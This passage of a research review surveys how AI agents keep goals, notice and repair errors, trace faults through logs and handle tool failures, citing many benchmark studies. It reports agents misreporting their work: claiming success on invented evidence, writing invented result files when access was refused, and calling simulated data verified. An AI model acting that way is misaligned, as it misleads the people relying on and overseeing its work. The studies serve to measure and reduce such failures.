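| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every kind of record saved work, but their effect on success was less consistent. The full log raised the solved rate for all three models, but the gains from the summary and notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. Records raised the solved rate most, by up to 19.4 percentage points, when the first agent had already seen a test fail and edited the code in response. The successor could not tell from the files alone what had failed or why the code had changed.

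The full log did best, although it made the opening prompt almost nine times as long as the notes did. Besides actions and results, the log contained the first agent's messages, where an agent may explain what it is trying to do. The experiment therefore measures the value of actions, results and reasons together, and doesn't show that a list of actions alone is enough.

*When Robots Do the Chores*, a 2026 benchmark study of a household robot agent, comes closer to separating the effects of goals and history. Removing the planner that breaks a task into subgoals cut goal completion by 18.6%. Removing the agent's memory of past episodes left goal completion almost unchanged but added 529 navigation steps. In this system, subgoals mattered more for completing tasks, while memory mainly saved effort. History mattered more for the desktop agent in *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), whose success rate fell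 from 63.3% to 50.0% without its accumulated task history, though that is a difference of only four of the 30 tasks.

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), deleting tool output from a coding agent's history did more harm than deleting its reasoning, which also complicates the case for recording reasons. One agent that never saw any tool output solved no tasks. When it lost its reasoning as well, it requested the same directory listing in every run until it reached the step limit. This is probably because a coding agent can often infer a command's purpose from the task description but can't infer its result. If so, written reasons should matter most for actions whose purpose is not obvious from the task.

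A written plan can also do harm. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent across four models and eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Agents solved more problems with this plan than with none, and periodic reminders could improve success further, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

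### How agents lose their goals

An agent can depart from a plan even while the plan is available. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that watches a coding agent and advises it when it strays. Departures were more common on harder problems with longer runs. Some departures continued because the agent could not or did not follow the advice.

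One remedy is to let the harness enforce the plan. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compares a plan that the agent can read in a scratchpad with one that also restricts its tool calls. Enforcement made the agent more reliable on the most demanding navigation tasks. But Hirzel and Jabbarvand's result suggests that enforcing a poor plan is risky, so the agent needs some way to revise it.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, reports a larger effect in a puzzle game. The agent's rate of abandoning its plan was 0 when ordinary software stored and executed the plan, and 1 without the store. The second figure is hard to interpret because the software worked out what the plan would have been but never showed it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. It also comes from only two usable runs, and no version of the agent completed a level in 52 runs.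 The experiment shows that the store controlled the agent's behaviour, but not that it helped the agent to succeed.

A goal can also disappear from the context. Pakhomov and colleagues mention the risk that compaction silently drops a constraint the user set earlier. Even when the goal is still in the context, a misleading history can outweigh it. In a stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models instructed to maximise profit kept to that goal under pressure. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. A session that takes over unfinished work should therefore get its goal from the original request and use the history only to see what has been done.

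## How often do agents notice and repair their own errors?

Goals and history help an agent recover only if it notices an error and then repairs it. To measure how often this happens, Duan and colleagues, whose study supplied the flight-search example, built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 agent runs containing 1,403 errors. In 986 runs, agents operated a desktop computer, editing documents and spreadsheets or using a browser, and in the other 273 they carried out tasks on websites. The agents had no outside help with their errors.

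### Counting errors and repairs

For each error, the annotators recorded the step where it began and specified what evidence in the record would show that the error, or the obstacle it had created, was gone. They counted the agent as recovered at the first step that met this criterion, whether it undid the mistake or found a valid way around it. They treated several failed repair attempts as part of one error, but counted an error that came back after a successful repair as a new one.

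Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models had disagreed, the researchers re-examined the whole run and settled the labels by discussion. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their judgement.

The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). Different models and harnesses did the two kinds of task, so the type of task may not fully explain the gap. The web recordings also lack screenshots, so the annotators relied on text feedback and may have missed some repairs.

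Successful repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. These medians exclude errors that the agents never repaired. If those errors were counted as taking infinitely many steps, the desktop median would fall roughly among the slowest tenth of successful desktop repairs. The web median would be infinite, because the agents never repaired most of their errors on web tasks.

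Agents tended to notice errors faster than they fixed them. In 553 of the 725 repairs, the agent visibly recognised the error first, typically about one step after making it. On desktop tasks, it repaired 73.3% of these errors within two further steps, but repair times for the rest varied much more, especially on the web. In the other 172 repairs, the agent gave no clear sign of noticing the error, as with the agent that kept switching between two product pages. The noticing times again cover only errors that the agent went on to repair, so they don't show how quickly agents notice errors in general.

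A supervisor who could tell which errors an agent will leave unrepaired would know when to step in. Duan and colleagues trained a program, ReCoF, to predict this from the goal and up to five steps ending at the error. On new desktop tasks, it identified 59% to 75% of the unrepaired errors, depending on the agent's model. A language model asked the same question identified 44% to 57%. The researchers did not test whether stepping in at those points would have helped.

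### Differences between models

A model can leave fewer errors behind either by making fewer or by repairing more. The counts in ReInBench allow a comparison of both:

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
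| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it left slightly fewer unrepaired in each run because it made fewer errors. Repair rate alone is therefore a poor measure of reliability.

Differences in which tasks went wrong for each model do not fully explain the ranking of repair rates. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. The median repair took two steps for all three models, so those with higher repair rates were not noticeably faster.

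The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the tasks on which Duan and colleagues found that at least one model repaired all its errors, all three models did so on only 7.8%, and just one did so on 52.9%. Some of this variation is probably luck, since each model attempted each task about once.

### Repairs and completed tasks

An agent can repair an error and still fail its task. Among the 727 runs with errors and a recorded outcome, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none.

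Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none, partly because a single remaining error can be enough to block a task. A run also needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, but only one to count as fully repaired or unrepaired, so the partly repaired group probably contains harder tasks.

The figures also don't prove that repairs caused the higher completion rate, because an easy task makes both repair and completion more likely. Two-fifths of the runs in which the agent repaired every known error still failed. About a fifth of the runs in which it repaired nothing succeeded, presumably because the errors didn't affect the part of the result that counted.

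### Did the agents learn from their first repair?

Duan and colleagues also studied runs in which an agent repaired one error and then made another. The agent repaired the second error 76.0% of the time if it was the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time if it was a different type. When the agent repaired both errors, the second repair took no longer than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, which is plausible because the first repair is in the log.

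However, an agent that learns nothing could produce almost the same repair rates. Suppose that half of all errors are of an easy type, which the agent repairs 90% of the time, and half are of a hard type, which it repairs 30% of the time. Every pair in the comparison starts with an error that the agent did repair, and the share of those that are easy is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%.$$

The agent's chance of repairing the next error is then

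$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 75\%$$

if it is of the same type, and

$$0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 45\%$$

if it is of the other type. The gap appears because a first repair is a sign that the error was easy, and a second error of the same type is then likely to be easy too.

The pairs are not independent either. Duan and colleagues matched each repaired error with every later error in the run, so a run with five successive repairs contributes ten pairs. A better test of learning would be to delete the first repair from the agent's context in some runs and check whether the second repair becomes less likely.

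### Evidence that no agent used

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of these the evidence was there when the error first occurred. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. In most of these runs, no agent mentioned it, but in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

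An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), and in 14 others an agent only expressed uncertainty. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it.

A new plan can fail in this way because the agent may change its next action but keep the false belief behind it. Suppose the agent in the Alex Turner run had noticed that it was getting nowhere and decided to send a reminder. It would still have believed that its first message had reached Alex, so it would probably have sent the reminder to the same wrong colleague. To recover, it had to check the recipient and drop the belief. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Magentic-One, a system whose lead agent keeps a progress ledger that can flag loops. When the lead agent made new plans,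 it kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form.

The study can't show how often agents recover, because all 95 runs had failed. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the researchers report no agreement rate with human annotators. Claude read each run in full, so it may have recognised evidence that was much less obvious to the agent at the time.

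The method also partly explains why the study found no response that fully removed the faulty state. In each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, so an error that the agents had completely repaired would not normally qualify. Wang and colleagues mention runs in which the agents repaired a genuine error and then failed because of another. Some agents also lost the chance to recover. In more than half of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

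### How feedback helps

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had human annotators mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs, both successful and failed, covering programming, command-line work and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

The 30.5% is lower than the repair rates in ReInBench partly because Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent solves the whole task, whereas Duan and colleagues count each local repair. Rahman and colleagues also define a mistake more narrowly, as a wrong decision that leads away from any path to a solution.

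Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test can expose an error the agent missed and a passing test can confirm the repair. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the researchers also found that agents mostly noticed a mistake after the environment returned an error message. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

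### Why is it hard for a model to check its own reasoning?

An agent that overlooks evidence in its own log may be unable to see that it is wrong. Early research on self-correction seemed to support this explanation. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that when language models reviewed their answers without outside information, the answers often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists several such negative results. One came from testing GPT-3 and Llama 2 without the tools that CRITIC, a self-correction method, normally uses to check a model's answers.

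These results did not show whether the models lacked the ability to find the errors or just failed to use it. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same wrong statement either as part of the user's message or as the beginning of their own answer. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own has the necessary knowledge. Tsui measured the gap as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the model's own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}.$$

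A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when the error is its own instead of a user's. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct themselves but didn't start doing so unprompted.

The likely cause is their training data. Most examples in ordinary chat training sets contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people tend to write and prefer polished answers. Examples generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, typically contain dozens of these words. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

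Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not show that models miss almost two-thirds of their own errors in practice. In a separate test on errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% when those errors appeared in a user's message. They may well have missed the rest partly because they lacked the knowledge to correct them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on how the harness labels a claim. Harnesses mark each piece of text in the context with a role, such as a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message,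 a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. A model passed only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives some of the results:

| Model and problems | Claim only in the model's reasoning | Claim repeated under the most effective label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 70.0% (memory note) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7% (memory note) |
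| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% (user's message) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% (user's message) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% (user's message or memory note) |

The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, where it ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. General warnings also did little. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it flagged the claim even less often, in 3.3% of cases.

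The labels had little effect on the final answers, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. Leaving the claim uncorrected may be acceptable in a school exercise, but in a long agent run it stays in the log, where a later step or another agent can rely on it.

In the opposite test, Chen and colleagues inserted wrong claims into arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This trust in its own reasoning resembles the two-box mistake, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence. The adoption rate for outside claims rose to 70% when an instruction told the model to treat a memory note containing the claim as true without checking it.

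Relabelling is more useful for studying the problem than for solving it, because someone must already know which claim is wrong, and finding the faulty step in a long log is often the harder part. The experiment also covered only short problems with known answers. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that flagging a reasoning error is different from choosing what to do after a failed tool call.

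Reasoning models had less to gain from the labels, but results were mixed. In a small test, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every wrong claim under every label. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning switched on, improved from 53.3% to 83.3% when the claim appeared as a memory note.

### Older models and longer tasks

ReInBench and the 95-run study both use models older than today's best. ReInBench covers the four models in the first table, and the 95 failed runs come from collections published in 2025. Models can now complete much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task leading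 coding agents complete unsupervised is doubling roughly twice a year.

An agent that completes long tasks must either make very few serious errors or repair most of them, but the time horizon doesn't show which. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability $e$, repairs a share $r$ of its errors, and fails if it leaves even one unrepaired. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - r)\bigr)^n.$$

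An agent with a 2% error rate per step and a 50% repair rate completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate or raising the repair rate to 75% doubles this length to about 138 steps, so task outcomes alone can't distinguish the two improvements.

In ReInBench, the number of errors per run fell by 48% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of errors that the agent left unrepaired fell from 54% to 34%. The drop in errors therefore contributed somewhat more to the improvement than better repair did. To find out whether this is also true of models with much longer horizons, researchers would need to count the errors and repairs in those models' runs.

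## How can a log show which step went wrong?

An agent usually notices an error from a symptom, such as an error message or a missing file. To repair the error, it has to search backwards through its log for the cause. The cause is often not the last action before the symptom, even though that action is the easiest to suspect.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. An agent that looked for the mistake only in its last action might create a new repository there, which would remove the error message but leave the site in the wrong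 place.

### How coding-agent failures develop

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 runs that failed, they marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted these labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

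| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point after which the agent never recovered | about 12 |
| First visible sign of the error | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In at least half of the failed runs, the point of no recovery was within one step of the decisive error. That point is a judgement made in hindsight. The agent did not recover afterwards, but it may have been able to.

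Most decisive errors (57.9%) came from misusing information available to the agent. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% from obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For example, one agent had to create a shared folder and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo, a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else.

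An assumption like this can produce many later errors that are easier to see. Rahman and colleagues had a language model classify mistakes as fresh errors or consequences of earlier ones. It labeled 69% of reasoning errors as fresh, but only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid commands. In programming runs, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. However, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, so there may be no one origin to find.

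Agents can waste many steps when they misdiagnose an error. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps agents took after the point of no recovery.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

A program that reasons from explicit facts can carry out the backward search exactly. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described the method, dependency-directed backtracking, in 1977 as part of a program for analysing electronic circuits. The program guessed the state of each transistor and worked out the voltages and currents that followed. When two results disagreed, it had to find the guesses responsible. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a general version of the necessary bookkeeping, which he called a truth maintenance system. The method has four steps:

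1. Store the reasons for each belief along with the belief.
2. When two beliefs contradict each other, follow their reasons back to the assumptions underneath.
3. Record that those assumptions cannot all be true together.
4. Withdraw one of them, along with every belief that has no other support, and keep the rest.

Suppose an agent is making a chart of a company's sales for 2025. It assumes that the sales file covers the whole year, that the amounts are in euros, and that the chart should have monthly bars. It then finds a different sales total in the company's accounts.

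| | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amounts in the file add up to 1.2 million | Read from the file |
| 2 | The file covers the whole year | Assumption |
| 3 | The amounts are in euros | Assumption |
| 4 | The chart should have monthly bars | Assumption |
| 5 | Sales for the year were €1.2 million | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Sales for the year were €2.4 million | Read from the accounts |

Beliefs 5 and 6 contradict each other. Belief 5 rests on assumptions 2 and 3, so the agent records that assumptions 2 and 3 cannot both be true. The contradiction gives it no reason to doubt the monthly bars, although that was its latest assumption.

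The agent first withdraws assumption 3 and supposes that the amounts are in dollars. But 1.2 million dollars is still far from €2.4 million, so it records a full year and dollars as a second impossible combination. If the amounts must be in one of the two currencies, the agent can conclude from the two records that the file does not cover the whole year. On its third attempt, it returns to euros and supposes that the file covers only half the year, which fits the accounts.

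A simpler method, chronological backtracking, always changes the latest choice first. If there are $k$ possible chart designs, it tries all of them with euros and then all of them with dollars before it changes the dates. It therefore succeeds on attempt $2k + 1$, which is the ninth attempt when there are four designs. Every irrelevant choice the agent makes after the real error adds to the wasted attempts.

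In dependency-directed backtracking, a contradiction proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, so the agent may need more evidence. A reading can also be wrong. The method cannot find an assumption that nobody recorded, such as the assumption that the file and the accounts cover the same branches of the company.

### What changes with language models

The log of a language-model agent contains commands, receipts and free text, but rarely a table of beliefs and reasons. An agent may write "the repository is ready" without marking this as an assumption or listing the later steps that depend on it. It may also act on an assumption without writing it down.

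The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its choice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anyone who relied on those explanations to find the cause of an error would miss it.

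Some log entries are false. In 26% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent claimed success based on evidence it had invented, usually at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. Records produced by the environment are therefore a better starting point for diagnosis than the agent's own account.

*DeFA* (2026) describes a program that builds a graph of the events in a run to try to reconstruct the missing links between them. The program connects events that are related by the log's formal structure, such as a tool call and its result, or by their meaning.

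*Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) combines quotations from an agent's reasoning with the history of the files it changed. The researchers applied this method to 95 attempted security fixes that left the code working but still insecure. The method assigned the failure an origin in 93 of them, though not necessarily the correct one. In 19 cases the agent had written the insecure code itself. In 14 of these, the method placed the origin before the agent wrote that code, so a search of the file changes alone would have started too late.

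### Can a language model find the faulty step?

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. In the original paper, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step.

Later methods have improved on this. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used one model to propose a faulty step and others to criticise the proposal. It identified the right step in 51.59% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 27.59% of runs by a hand-built team. Run length probably explains part of the gap, since the median run had 10 steps in the first group and about 33 in the second.

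The labels are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error rather than the decisive step, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the step that humans had labeled. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying successful runs up to a certain step and then inserting an error, so the cause of each failure is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

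Rahman and colleagues tested six large models on natural errors. The models had to find the first mistake that human annotators had marked in each failed run.

| Tasks | Average steps per run | Exact step found, worst to best model | Within three steps, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 28 | 7.2% to 26.8% | 48.7% |
| Command-line work | 33 | 22.7% to 32.3% | 54.2% |
| Scientific data analysis | 10 | 36.8% to 63.2% | 84.2% |

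The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a margin of three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on human labels, and it located mistakes more accurately than the large models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt. Scout can therefore recognise a good run, but this result doesn't show whether its diagnoses help an agent recover from a mistake.

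All these models read finished runs, but an agent needs a diagnosis while it can still recover. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had passed the point of no recovery. When told just the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed it. A log can look sensible to a reader who doesn't know the goal, and when the researchers added the task's main requirements, the model caught 28.8%. For runs in which the agent had neglected a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%.

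### Testing a suspected step

Saying that a step went wrong means predicting that the run would have ended differently if that step had been different. Reading the log cannot confirm this prediction, because an event that is common in failed runs may not cause failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from an earlier study, where failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs.

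A direct test restores the state just before step $i$, changes the step and lets the agent continue. Language models vary from run to run, so the test also needs reruns without the change. The effect of the step is

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ changed}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ unchanged}).$$

A large share of repaired failures might also have been fixed by simply rerunning the task. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) reports that Luan and colleagues repaired 20.15% of 536 failures by intervening at a point they had traced from the symptom. Rerunning without guidance repaired 6.90%, so chance alone could account for about a third of the successes. *MASIF* (2026) reports that correcting a suspected step rescued substantially more runs than an unchanged replay in four of seven set-ups with teams of agents.

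Some failures do not depend on any particular step. *Before the Fall* describes a test that compares the chance of failure from a point within a run with the chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 contained a point from which failure was more likely than at the start. In five others, the agent was likely to fail from the beginning, and the test gave unstable results for the remaining seven.

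A rerun can also improve the diagnosis. In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a suspected step, replay the run with a matching correction, and use the result to revise their choice. *VERSE* (2026) guards against lucky results by counting a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid reruns. They start from a user's complaint and ask a language model to judge the proposed repairs. This saves computation and causes no new side effects, but the result is still a prediction.

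Even a successful rerun doesn't prove that the error began at the changed step. In the website example, the agent could have rescued the run at step 22 by moving the finished pages into the repository. To find where the error began, a tester would have to try changing earlier steps too.

The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout,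 so the mismatch may not matter for every diagnosis. However, none of the existing rerun methods Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reported how closely its restored states matched the original.

### Does a diagnosis improve the repair?

Lin and colleagues also tested whether hints help an agent correct itself. Pakhomov and colleagues report that in this test the agent made the right correction 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 35.6% with no hint. The placebo hint therefore added 10.7 percentage points, perhaps by prompting the agent to look again, and correct content added another 32.4.

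Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the placebo runs used a setting that made the model's output slightly more random, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The correct hints also proposed a repair, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the location of the error would help by itself.

Other experiments found smaller benefits. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 reasoning problems it had failed. It solved 18.5% of them with a diagnosis and 15.1% without one. At most about 16% of the failures contained any correct work before the first identifiable error. In the rest, the model had to start again from the beginning on problems it already found hard.

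Jha compared three ways of repairing short programs that had failed their tests. One replaced the lines that the failing tests pointed to, another replaced an equally long stretch of unrelated code, and the third wrote a new program from scratch. For 177 programs in which the tests identified suspect lines, writing a new program succeeded 10.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for replacing the suspect lines. Overall, replacing the suspect lines did better than replacing unrelated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

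The targeted edits did badly partly because the model reproduced the deleted lines exactly in 48.9% of its attempts to fill a gap. Diagnosis was also rarely possible with only the tests that a user would normally have. Jha could identify suspect lines in only 9.0% of 488 failed programs, mainly because many of the programs passed all of those tests.

These results seem to conflict with those of Luan and colleagues, whose guided reruns did much better than unguided ones. Jha points out that Luan and colleagues' method regenerated everything after the chosen point, whereas the targeted edits had to fit between unchanged lines. A diagnosis is probably most useful when it lets the agent keep a long stretch of good work and freely redo what follows. A short program has little to keep, so the agent loses almost nothing by starting over.

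The best kind of hint may also depend on the task. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), hints about the errors behind a failure did better on web research (17.2%) than hints that described only the failure (10.3%). But in programming, limiting the hints to the errors ranked most important made results worse. Each benchmark had only 29 to 36 runs, so these differences amount to a few tasks.

A long repair can be a sign of a wrong diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. They suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once a repair runs well past the usual length of a successful one. A long repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong, since difficult errors may take longer to fix, but it is a good reason to check the assumptions behind the diagnosis.

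## How does a log help an agent try again?

When an action appears to fail, an agent can repeat it, change it, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends on the kind of error. If the action could have changed something outside the agent, the choice also depends on whether the action really failed.

### Four kinds of error

Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by the response they call for:

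| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | An edit fails because the agent left the text to replace empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | A data service refuses access without a token that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

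When an agent can't find a file, it may have the wrong path, need another command, or have to report that the file doesn't exist.

Five of the six models in the researchers' first study repeated a call after a transient error at most 37% of the time, and one of the five never did. Retrying too often is also a risk. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that never retries bad requests or failed logins, and that waits between half a second and about 32 seconds before retrying other calls. It also warns that retry limits multiply when several layers of software retry independently. If a network library, a tool and an agent each make up to four attempts, the service could receive 64 requests. One shared count of attempts would prevent this.

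### How the error reaches the model

Woo and colleagues tested whether 13 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, act differently when they receive the same error in different ways. Normally, the error appears only as the output of the failed call. In other versions, the software added a note that repeated the call and the error, then gave a sentence of advice such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." One version deleted the failed call and its output and attached the note to the user's original request. Another kept them and put the note in a new user message after them.

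The experiment shows that the position of the advice matters. After a transient error, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call in the normal version, repeated it in 8% of cases when the advice followed the error in the tool's output, and always repeated it when the advice replaced the failed exchange. Because the advice told the model what to do, the experiment doesn't measure how well models diagnose errors.

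Deleting the failed exchange made Llama models much less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases in the normal version but in only 2% when the software deleted the exchange. When the software kept the exchange and added the note in a new message, the model always stopped.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped even in the normal version. With the failed exchange deleted, it stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed exchange, and in 58 of 60 when its history contained three failed exchanges.

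For the other models, keeping the exchange made almost no difference on the artificial test cases. At 30 points taken from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly in 57.8% of cases with the exchange and 45.6% without it. The gap for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers then added the version that keeps the exchange to the software that runs the models. This software had to recognise and classify errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately makes tools fail, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, even though it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the benchmark's explicit errors. ToolMaze also counts stopping as a success when a tool has failed permanently, so not all of the gain comes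 from completed tasks.

On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks, the software produced no measurable gain. Woo and colleagues suggest that one corrected step may not change the final state of a long task. The software had a clearer effect in 12 runs of a coding agent in which a data service refused access. The agent reported the problem every time when it had the notes, but wrote a file of invented results in five of the 12 runs without them.

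### When is a retry dangerous?

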